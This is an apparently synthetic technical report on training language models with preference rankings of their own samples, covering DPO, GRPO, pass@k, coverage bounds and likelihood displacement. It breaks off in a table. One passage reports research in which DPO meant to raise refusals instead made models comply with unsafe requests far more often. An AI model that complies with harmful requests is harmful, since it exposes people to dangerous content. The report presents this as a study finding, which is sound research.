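# Self-generated preference data and the narrowing of what a model can learn

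## What it means to train a model on rankings of its own samples

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers build it in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. During post-training, developers adjust the network so that it follows instructions, declines some requests or solves problems more reliably. Much of post-training uses a method usually called preference training, in which a person or a program picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training then makes answers like it more likely.

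Often the model being trained writes both of the answers that are ranked. Nobody then has to write a good answer, and training corrects mistakes the model really makes. But if every example is something the model has already written, it is hard to see how training could add behaviour the model lacks. And if each round favours some of its answers over the rest, its answers may become less varied, an effect this report calls narrowing. Both concerns depend on what it means for a model to "already" produce something, which is a question of how probable that output is.

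### A model as a distribution over answers

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A sampling program draws one token, appends it and repeats the step until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

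$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(t_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(t_2 \mid x, t_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(t_T \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{T-1})$$

Here x is the prompt, and y is an answer of T tokens, t₁ to t_T. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. θ is the network's parameters, the numbers that can be adjusted. For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and a "sample" is one answer drawn from it. Researchers call this distribution a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions.

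### One training cycle

In each cycle, the model writes two or more answers to a prompt. A judge ranks them, which produces a preference pair with one answer labeled "chosen" and another labeled "rejected". An update then changes the model's parameters to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this cycle at Meta on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. For everyday requests, which have no single right answer, a second network called a reward model scored each answer. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. For mathematics, a program compared each final result with a reference solution, and the researchers picked one correct answer at random as chosen and one incorrect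 answer as rejected. If the samples were all correct or all incorrect, they could not form a pair, so they skipped the prompt for that step.

### From a ranking to an update

To learn from a ranking, one needs an assumption about how rankings arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden numerical quality, its reward r, and that the better answer wins a comparison more often the larger its lead:

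$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for the same prompt, and r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' rewards. The symbol σ denotes the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't change it.

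The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model to such comparisons and then trains the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, normally a fixed copy of the model from before this stage. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and because the policy could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

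Their own method, DPO, drops the separate reward model. Under the penalised objective, the best policy ties an answer's reward to how far its probability has risen above the reference model's (the next section gives the formula). The reward can therefore be rewritten in terms of the policy itself. One awkward term remains, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two answers. The result is a loss, a number that training tries to make small. It is built on a ratio, ρ(y), which measures how many times more likely an answer y has become since training began:

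$$\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With this shorthand the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here y_w is the chosen answer (w for "win"), y_l is the rejected answer (l for "lose"), π_θ is the policy being trained, and π_ref is the reference model. 𝔼 is the average over all preference pairs. The positive number β controls how close the policy stays to the reference model. When β is large, a small shift in probability already counts as a large difference in reward, so shifting further reduces the loss very little.

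At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693, the same as for a 50/50 guess. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β = 0.1 the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × log 4, or 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. Each update pushes up the log-probability of the chosen answer and pushes down that of the rejected one, more strongly for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

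### Who wrote, who ranked, and when

The loss has no term for where the answers came from or who compared them, so it is easy to conflate three decisions that a developer can make separately.

Preference data can differ in who wrote the answers and who ranked them. On-policy answers are sampled from the current version of the model in training, while off-policy answers come from another model, a person or a clearly older version of the same model. The judge may be a person, a reward model, an answer checker or the model itself (a later section covers self-judging). Here, "self-generated preference data" means pairs in which the model wrote both answers, whoever ranked them. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the source of the answers but kept the judge fixed. They took existing answers from a public dataset,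 sampled others from the models in training, and had a single ranking model, PairRM, label both sets. A difference in outcome therefore cannot come from a difference between judges.

The remaining decision is how often, if at all, the model writes fresh answers during training. Lanchantin and colleagues varied this by generating answers with a separate copy of the model, which they refreshed from the model in training every s updates. Training is fully online when s = 1, semi-online when s = 10 or 100, and offline if the copy is never refreshed. Iterative DPO is closer to offline, because it completes a whole round of training before sampling again.

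| Set-up | Who writes the answers | Who ranks them | Fresh answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic DPO outline (Rafailov and colleagues) | the reference model | people | no |
| Off-policy arm (Sun and colleagues) | outside sources, through a public dataset | PairRM | no |
| On-policy arm (Sun and colleagues) | the model in training | PairRM | before a new round |
| Online DPO on mathematics (Lanchantin and colleagues) | the model in training | an answer checker | at every update |

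The terms "offline" and "off-policy" describe different properties of the data. If the model writes all its answers once, before training, the data are on-policy at the first update, and each update moves the policy further from them, though they remain self-generated throughout. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), likewise separates the source of the answers from whether the dataset is fixed, and it classes replayed answers from earlier policies as off-policy.

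### When a behaviour is out of reach

The doubt about self-generated data is often that training cannot teach anything "outside the model's distribution", which, taken literally, excludes almost nothing. A model's *support* is the set of answers it gives a probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite answer the generation rules permit has some positive probability, because the softmax never outputs an exact zero from finite scores. Even a very weak model's support includes a correct proof of a hard theorem, along with every string of gibberish. Real exclusions come mostly from the sampling program, which may cut off the least likely tokens before it draws. Li and Liu (2026) therefore call strict support "too weak for capability analysis" in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*.

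So "outside the distribution" nearly always means "too rare to appear in the samples". Rarity here refers to a kind of answer rather than one exact wording. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, yet the model may write an equivalent answer in different words on every attempt. For a mathematics problem, the relevant figure is p, the total probability of all the answers a checker would accept.

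The standard measure built on p is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the samples are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each sample has a probability p = 0.001 of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer is 6.2% with 64 samples and 63.2% with 1,000. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 samples. A developer who draws 64 answers per prompt would therefore see no correct answer on about 15 of every 16 prompts of this difficulty, although the model can in principle solve all of them.

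In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper on the programming model Codex, gave the estimate that most later work uses. They drew n samples (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed the share of all possible groups of k that contain at least one success:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

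Putting the observed success rate c/n into the formula above gives a biased estimate. With one success in 200 samples and k = 100, it gives 39%. The unbiased estimate is 50%, because a random half of the samples includes the one success half the time. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, this estimate holds only if the samples are independent draws from the model and n is reasonably large relative to k.

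Codex also shows how much repeated attempts can raise the share of problems solved. Its success rates on three example problems were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Across 164 programming problems, it solved 28.8% with a single sample per problem, while one of Chen and colleagues' models solved more than 70% with 100 samples per problem. They also found that a higher temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, worked better with many samples per problem because the samples were more diverse.

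This suggests a more useful notion, *effective support*, meaning the answers likely enough to appear within a stated number of samples. Wu, Xuan and colleagues give the rule of thumb that successes with a probability far below 1/n rarely appear in n samples. Zhao and colleagues instead apply a threshold to each step, which consists of the text so far and the next token. This can capture cases where a model rarely or never makes the right first move but would finish the solution well if it did. Li and Liu similarly distinguish between behaviour in the "tail", which is rare but appears complete with enough samples, and behaviour behind a "barrier", which requires a chain of unlikely intermediate steps.

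For a given prompt, number of samples and sampling settings, can training on self-generated preference data bring a new behaviour into effective support, or does it only shift probability among answers that were already turning up? The DPO loss gives some reason to doubt that it can add new behaviour, because, as Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, it has no explicit signal to promote a good answer that is missing from the pairs. The answer also depends on how many samples are drawn. If training raises a behaviour's frequency from one in 10,000 to one in ten, the behaviour looks new to someone who draws 64 samples, but someone who draws 100,000 would have seen it before training. Any claim about whether a model has learned something new is therefore incomplete without the number of samples.

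### Why reinforcement learning with a correctness check bears on this

Much of the evidence comes from a related method, RL with verifiable rewards, which developers use to train models on mathematics and code. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one correct or incorrect, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. This also amounts to ranking the model's own samples, by correctness.

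GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the most common algorithm of this kind, scores each answer by how far its reward lies above or below its group's average. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed in *It Takes Two* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update points from the average incorrect answer towards the average correct one, the same kind of contrast that DPO draws within a pair. They tested the idea by cutting the group from 16 answers to two, so that each group gives either a correct–incorrect pair or no training signal. On five mathematics benchmarks, with models of up to seven billion parameters, the two-answer version kept 98.1% of the 16-answer version's average performance while using an eighth of the samples. Individual results varied more. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a school competition, one model's pass@32 was 47% with pairs and 56% with groups of 16, while another's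 was 39% with pairs and 34% with groups of 16.

RL with verifiable rewards still differs from basic DPO in several ways. It usually draws more samples per prompt, it resamples from the current policy throughout training, and its checker is far more reliable than a reward model's score for an essay, although many checkers look only at the final result and so accept right answers reached by bad reasoning. A developer can remove most of these differences. When Lanchantin and colleagues gave DPO fresh samples at every update and a correctness check, it scored 58.7% on the Math500 benchmark, compared with 58.1% for GRPO. The model scored 47.4% before training and 53.7% after offline DPO.

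RL with verifiable rewards is therefore a relatively favourable case. If it fails to reach a behaviour despite large groups, constant resampling and an accurate judge, ordinary preference training on the same model is unlikely to do better by the same route. Its successes are weaker evidence about preference training, because they may depend on those advantages. Preference training does have an advantage when every sample is wrong. A correctness check then gives all the samples the same score, so the prompt contributes no update, whereas a reward model can still prefer the least bad answer and move the policy towards it.

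## What one round of ranking can change

If one round of preference training ranked every possible answer perfectly, the objective behind DPO would give an exact formula for the round's best outcome. Under that formula, a rare answer can become the usual one in a single round. But a real round ranks only the answers it samples, which causes most of its limits.

### The best policy under a penalty

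For one prompt, let q(y) be the probability that the new policy gives answer y, and let r(y) be the answer's reward. The objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q has moved from the reference model:

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The best q makes J as large as possible while its probabilities still add up to one. The usual tool for such a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero gives

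$$r(y) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\Big) - \lambda = 0$$

and solving for q(y) gives

$$q^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

The new probability is the old one multiplied by an exponential in the reward and divided by Z, which makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective J(q) then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of q from q*. That divergence is zero when q equals q* and positive otherwise, so q* is the single best policy.

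Taking logarithms of the formula gives the reward as β log(q*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The β log Z term cancels out of the DPO loss because Z is the same for every answer to a prompt.

### How far a rare answer can rise

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. A is common and worthless, B is less common and somewhat better, C is very rare and much better, and the model never gives D.

| Answer | Reward | Before | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.25 |
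|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.900 | 0.757 | 0.442 | 0.005 |
| B | 1 | 0.099 | 0.226 | 0.359 | 0.032 |
| C | 3 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.198 | 0.963 |
| D | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula only multiplies an answer's starting probability. C rises 17-fold at β = 1 and 963-fold at β = 0.25. If rewards lie between 0 and a maximum R, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(R/β), which here is about 20 for β = 1 and about 163,000 for β = 0.25. At β = 0.25, the only limit that matters is that a probability cannot exceed one. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

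To see when one answer overtakes another, divide their two formulas. Z cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{q^*(C)}{q^*(A)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} + \frac{r(C) - r(A)}{\beta}$$

C starts out 900 times less likely than A, a difference of 6.8 in log probability, but its reward is 3 higher. C becomes more likely than A when 3/β exceeds 6.8, which means β must be below about 0.44. Li and Liu point out that reward training can therefore seem to change a model's behaviour suddenly, because near such a threshold a small change in β or in the reward gap moves a lot of probability.

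### The answer has to turn up first

The formula uses the reward of every possible answer, but a training round has rewards or rankings only for the answers it sampled. Like the rare answers in the previous section, C appears about once in a thousand samples, so a set of 64 samples contains it only about 6% of the time. If the developer draws two samples per prompt, about two pairs in a thousand contain it.

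When C is missing, the data are the same whether its reward is 3 or −3. The judge compares A with B, and learning their difference correctly moves the model towards B. The effect on C depends on how the update affects unsampled answers, which the next section covers. Even when C appears, one comparison reveals little about the size of its lead, because an answer with a much smaller lead would usually win too. The jump to 0.963 assumes that the true gap has been learned.

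A real training set has many prompts, so sampling can find rare good answers on some of them. If 10,000 prompts each had a good answer as rare as C, 64 samples per prompt would turn up such an answer on about 620 of them. The same network handles every prompt, so what it learns on those may carry over to the rest. The calculation for a single prompt leaves this out.

### When every sample scores the same

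A model can also learn nothing from a round with many samples. If the two answers in a pair are identical, the two ratios in the DPO loss are equal, so the loss is log 2 for every policy and its gradient is zero. If the answers differ but are equally good, a judge who must choose effectively picks at random. At the start of training, the two possible labels push the model in exactly opposite directions, so they cancel on average. If a correctness check is used instead, both answers get the same result and there is no pair to train on.

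The same thing happens in group-based RL. In GRPO, each of the G answers to a prompt gets an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, r̄ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, spell out what follows when all G answers fail. Every r_i is 0, so r̄ = 0 and s = 0, and every advantage is 0/ε = 0. The update multiplies each advantage by a gradient g_i, the direction in which answer i becomes more likely. The prompt's contribution to the reward part of the update is therefore

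$$0\cdot g_1 + 0\cdot g_2 + \cdots + 0\cdot g_G = 0$$

If the training includes a KL penalty, the penalty can still pull the policy back towards the reference model, but nothing pushes it towards a solution. A group of all correct answers also has zero advantage, since each reward equals the average, but this matters less because the model can already solve the problem.

If each answer is correct with probability p, a group of G answers contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For p = 0.001 and groups of 16, that is 1.6%, so more than 98% of groups on such a problem are wasted. A lone success gets an advantage of √(G − 1), about 3.9 for a group of 16, while each failure gets about −0.26. The method therefore responds strongly to a rare success, but as Cai and colleagues stress, groups most often contain no successes on problems just beyond the model's reach.

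### How long the search can take

In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) analysed how bad this dependence on luck can get in the smallest possible case, a two-armed bandit, where a learner repeatedly picks one of two options and gets feedback only on the one it picked. Here the options are two answers to a single prompt, *a* with reward 1 and *b* with reward ½. The reference model gives *a* with the tiny probability ε = e^(−c/β), where c is at most 1/8.

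The learner runs online DPO, drawing two fresh answers from its current policy in every round. Both are b with probability (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε. A pair of two b's gives every policy the same loss, so the learner may keep the reference model and start the next round from the same place. Even after 1/(2ε) rounds, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that a has never appeared. In that case, every policy the learner has produced is at least 1/8 below the best achievable value of J. This is because moving all the probability to a would raise the average reward by at least 1/4, with a penalty of β log(1/ε), which equals c and so is at most 1/8.

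Xie and colleagues conclude that online DPO can fail for as many as ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The number is this large mostly because the good answer, a, is so rare. A smaller β makes rarer answers worth reaching, and the proof picks a reference model in which a is about as rare as that allows. The same conclusion holds for offline and iterative DPO. This is a worst-case result, so the failure occurs for some reference model, but not for one that already gives a one time in ten.

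The bound also doesn't apply to every learner. Xie and colleagues add a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of answers the learner has already drawn, so that it tries others. They prove that, under certain conditions on the problem, this version needs only a moderate number of comparisons even when the starting model almost never gives the good answer.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, showed that the cost comes back elsewhere. They count two expenses separately: reward queries, which are requests to score an answer, and calls to the sampler, which produce the answers. Their measure of coverage is the largest factor by which the best policy raises any answer's probability:

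$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{y}\; \frac{q^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

This coefficient is roughly the number of samples needed to draw a high-reward answer by chance, so a large coefficient means poor coverage. In the four-answer example at β = 0.25, the coefficient is 963, and it takes 1,000 samples on average to draw the first C.

Their lower bound uses one prompt with a single hidden good answer among very many. The learner may sample from the reference model or from any other policy in the class it is training. It can search blindly for a policy that makes the hidden answer likely, which takes a number of tries that grows exponentially with the number of adjustable parameters, or it can draw from the reference model until the answer appears, which takes about C_cov draws. If there are enough parameters, any learner that scores fewer than an eighth of all possible answers needs at least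 the smaller of C_cov and e^(1/(2β)) sampler calls, up to a constant factor.

The theorem assumes a simplified model in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features of each answer, and some setting of those weights gives the best policy. It also requires every answer the learner scores to come from the sampler, so it does not cover solutions written by a person or a stronger model.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to the bound. It draws many answers from the reference model and collects scores only when a pair differs in a way its earlier data do not cover. The number of scores it needs does not grow with C_cov, but the number of samples does, so choosing carefully what to rank can greatly reduce the judging but not the sampling.

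One way to avoid this problem is to search in smaller steps. If the best policy doubles the probability of the right token at each of 100 steps, C_cov for the whole answer can reach 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, even though no single step is hard. Foster and colleagues prove that if a learner can restart from partial answers, the amount of search it needs depends on the per-token factor instead, provided that the best policy also has the simple weighted form at every token. They leave open how to design such algorithms for full neural networks, whose features change during training.

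These bounds concern how long it takes to draw a first useful sample. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) observe in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that the bounds do not describe how quickly the error falls after that. They prove that if a learner draws all n of its pairs from the starting model, then in the worst case the KL divergence between the learned policy and the best one shrinks no faster than in proportion to C/n, where C is a related measure of coverage. Poor coverage therefore increases the number of samples needed even after the good answer has appeared. Resampling from the updated model can improve coverage, as a later section describes.

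### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) extends this kind of analysis from a single prompt to a population of prompts, and from DPO to RL with verifiable rewards. It studies models that write answers of N tokens from a vocabulary of k. Each prompt has exactly one correct answer, and the reward is 1 only if the whole answer matches it. Training adjusts a single layer of weights on top of fixed features. The analysis also assumes a margin γ, meaning that some setting of the weights scores the correct next token at least γ above every other token whenever the answer so far is correct.

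If the base model already has a reasonable chance α of success on a prompt, a variant of policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, can raise that chance to 1 − ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries. This number is quite manageable for a prompt with a 1% success rate, where 1/α is 100.

The difficulty comes from the prompts on which the base model is least likely to succeed. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu rank all prompts by the base model's chance of success and define the likelihood quantile, Q(ε), as the chance at the fraction ε from the bottom. If Q(0.05) = 0.001, the base model succeeds at most once in a thousand attempts on the worst 5% of prompts. In the worst case, getting the average error below ε takes about 1/(Q(ε)γ²) reward queries, whatever algorithm the developer uses. If the base model does no better than random guessing on those prompts, Q(ε) is k^(−N),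 and the number of queries grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier.

Better pretraining does not remove the barrier in this setting. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, every pretraining method can, in the worst case, leave Q(ε) at the level of random guessing. With substantially more, ordinary supervised training reduces the error to about ε, so RL can add little.

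They also ran the process on a synthetic task with 128-token answers and a vocabulary of 32. The prompts fell into 32 clusters, and at the centres of four of them the base model's chance of success was below 10⁻¹². Training with a reward for the whole answer drew about four million samples and did not improve the success rate on any of the four. At those probabilities, even one success was very unlikely. The success rate on these prompts rose when the reward checked the answer after every token. In theory, step-by-step rewards cut the worst case from about k^N queries to about N × k, or here from about 10¹⁹³ to 4,096, ignoring the factor for the margin.

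The assumptions are strong. Real questions usually have many acceptable answers, and their combined probability can be far larger than that of any one wording. Real networks also change their features during training. And since the bound holds for the least helpful distribution of prompts, it does not rule out that practice on solvable problems could make the others easier under a different distribution. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to handle noisy answers and answers without a clear margin, and how to learn accurate step-by-step rewards.

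They also compared Qwen3-8B, an open model, with its base version on 500 mathematics problems. Post-training raised the likelihood quantile over much of the range, but both versions scored zero on the hardest problems. This is weak evidence of a barrier because they drew only 64 answers per problem, and a model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

### Eliciting a capability or creating one

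If a round of training can raise an answer's frequency from one in a thousand to nearly always, has the model gained a capability or only begun to use one it already had? Li and Liu use the exponential formula to address this question. In physics, free energy is a system's energy minus its temperature times its entropy, a measure of disorder. At a fixed temperature, the system settles where its free energy is lowest. Li and Liu treat the negative of the reward as energy and β as the temperature, and the KL penalty takes the place of the entropy term. Minimising this free energy is the same as maximising J, so the solution is again q*.

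Li and Liu then give the same description of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. An answer gets low energy if it is more common in the examples than in the model's own output. With the right choice of energy, the formula returns exactly the distribution of the examples. Both methods therefore reweight what the model already does, and Li and Liu argue that one cannot tell whether a capability is new from whether training used imitation or rewards.

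They ask whether the training changed the model's accessible support, meaning the behaviours it can practically produce with finite budgets for sampling, search and training. This is close to effective support but defines the budget more broadly. Training elicits a capability if it reweights behaviours inside the accessible support, and creates one if it brings in behaviours from outside. They divide the possibilities into four regimes. In the first and easiest, the model already shows the behaviour often and training makes it reliable. The second is the tail, which includes C, where training can amplify a behaviour once sampling has found it. In the third, the behaviour lies behind a barrier of unlikely steps, and the developer has to change how the model generates its attempts, for instance with search, tools or rewards for partial progress.

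In the last regime, called "unsupported", the base model gives the behaviour a probability of zero, as with D. An example answer of this kind would need infinite energy to fit the formula, which is then no longer well defined. Li and Liu add that when a model trains on its own output, no reward can reinforce such behaviour because no sample shows it. They think new data, stronger pretraining or a different architecture could still supply it.

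A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so this regime is best understood as the limit of increasingly rare behaviour. The four synthetic clusters with success rates below 10⁻¹² are a practical example. If the zero comes from a sampling program that cuts off unlikely tokens, changing the program's settings removes it without any training. A model can still learn from outside examples when the energy is infinite, but reweighting no longer describes that change, and Li and Liu count such examples as new information.

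Li and Liu offer a vocabulary and a way of sorting cases, but they report no experiments. They say that accessible support has no unique estimator, so the line between eliciting a capability and creating one depends on the sampling budget. They advise testing the base model with a much larger sampling budget before crediting training with a new capability. They also recommend comparing RL with supervised training on the model's own best-scoring samples, since ordinary example answers may not contain the rare successes that RL could select.

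## How training on pairs changes answers that were never sampled

The reweighting formula treats every answer as a separate item with its own probability, but a neural network produces all its answers from the same parameters. An update computed from two answers therefore also changes the probabilities of answers that nobody sampled or ranked. These side effects could make good answers that are missing from the model's samples more likely, but they can also make the answer the judge preferred less likely.

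### What the DPO gradient controls

For a single preference pair, training moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\omega\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

$$\omega = \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_l) - \beta\log\rho(y_w)\big)$$

The bracket combines a push towards the chosen answer with an equally weighted push away from the rejected one. The factor ω is the weighting that Rafailov and colleagues found necessary. It starts at one half and shrinks slowly as the policy's ranking of the pair improves. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.1 only when the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. In answers of several hundred tokens, small changes at each token can multiply to a factor that large. Training can therefore keep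 pushing long after the policy ranks the pair correctly.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. In the earlier example, training doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The loss would fall just as far if training halved the chosen answer's probability and cut the rejected one's to an eighth. If both started at 2%, they would end at 1% and 0.25%. The other 2.75 percentage points would move to other answers, and the loss would be the same whether those answers were good or bad.

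To see how a push towards an answer can end up lowering it, write g(y) for the gradient of log π_θ(y | x), the direction in parameter space that raises answer y fastest. A small step of size η changes the log-probability of any answer y by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\omega\,\big[g(y)\cdot g(y_w) - g(y)\cdot g(y_l)\big]$$

Training makes an answer that was never sampled more likely if its gradient overlaps more with the chosen answer's gradient, g(y_w), than with the rejected answer's, g(y_l). For the chosen answer, this difference in overlap is |g(y_w)|² − g(y_w)·g(y_l), which is negative if the overlap between the two gradients exceeds the squared length of g(y_w). In that case, the push away from the rejected answer lowers the chosen answer's probability more than the direct push raises it.

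### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines *likelihood displacement* as a fall in the chosen answers' log-probability during successful training. It is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example if they mean the opposite.

Their simplest experiment used a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and one-token answers. They first trained each model briefly on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one pair. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes"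 fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it shifted to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". Across the three models they tested, the preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run.

The network's last layer helps explain why training on a pair changes answers that were never sampled. The network turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden state, and every token in the vocabulary also has a vector. A token's score is the dot product of the two. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues show that the update shifts the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The more closely another token's vector aligns with this difference, the more its score rises.

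Suppose each vector is a single number on a scale from denial to agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1. A step of one unit in that direction raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers those of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2. A model that started with 85% "No", 10% "Never" and 5% "Yes" would end with 68% "No", 3% "Never" and 29% "Yes". The ratio of "No" to "Never" has increased, as the loss requires, but the probability of "Yes" has also risen nearly six-fold.

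For longer answers, the analysis leads to a similarity score that uses the sums of the hidden states along each answer, H_w for the chosen one and H_l for the rejected one:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - |H_w|^2$$

CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) has the same form as the condition above with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the chosen answer will become less likely. The derivation makes a simplification by treating hidden states as numbers that training can adjust freely, so Razin and colleagues tested the score on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by training on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The results followed exactly the predicted order, with chosen answers losing more probability in higher-scoring groups and becoming more likely in low-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the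 losses.

A second experiment shows the same problem with self-generated preference data. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers per unsafe request from each model, marked refusals as better than compliant answers, and used the ranking model PairRM to break ties. The models already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO then cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, although it was meant only to increase refusals. The trained model complied with some prompts where both samples had been refusals.

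This is direct evidence that ranking a model's own samples can greatly change how often it gives a kind of answer absent from most of the pairs. It does not show that training created a new kind of answer, because the models already complied with a fifth to a quarter of the requests beforehand. The cause appears to be pairs of similar answers. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, DPO raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rates fell again when they kept more. They also note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign.

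### What happens when training rejects an unlikely answer

The softmax itself also moves probability between answers. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, examine a single choice with fixed features and look only at the push against a rejected option. If p_i is the probability of option i, z_i its score and y the rejected option, one step of size η gives

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\,p_i \;\;(i \neq y), \qquad z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta\,(1 - p_y)$$

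A training step against one option raises the score of every other option in proportion to its probability, so the most likely of these gains the most. For example, if options A, B and C have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, one step of size 1 against C raises the score of A by 0.90 and that of B by 0.09, and lowers that of C by 0.99. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its score change gives 2.214, 0.098 and 0.004, and dividing these by their sum gives the first result in this table.

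| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| After one step against C | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.002 |
| After one step against B | 0.980 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
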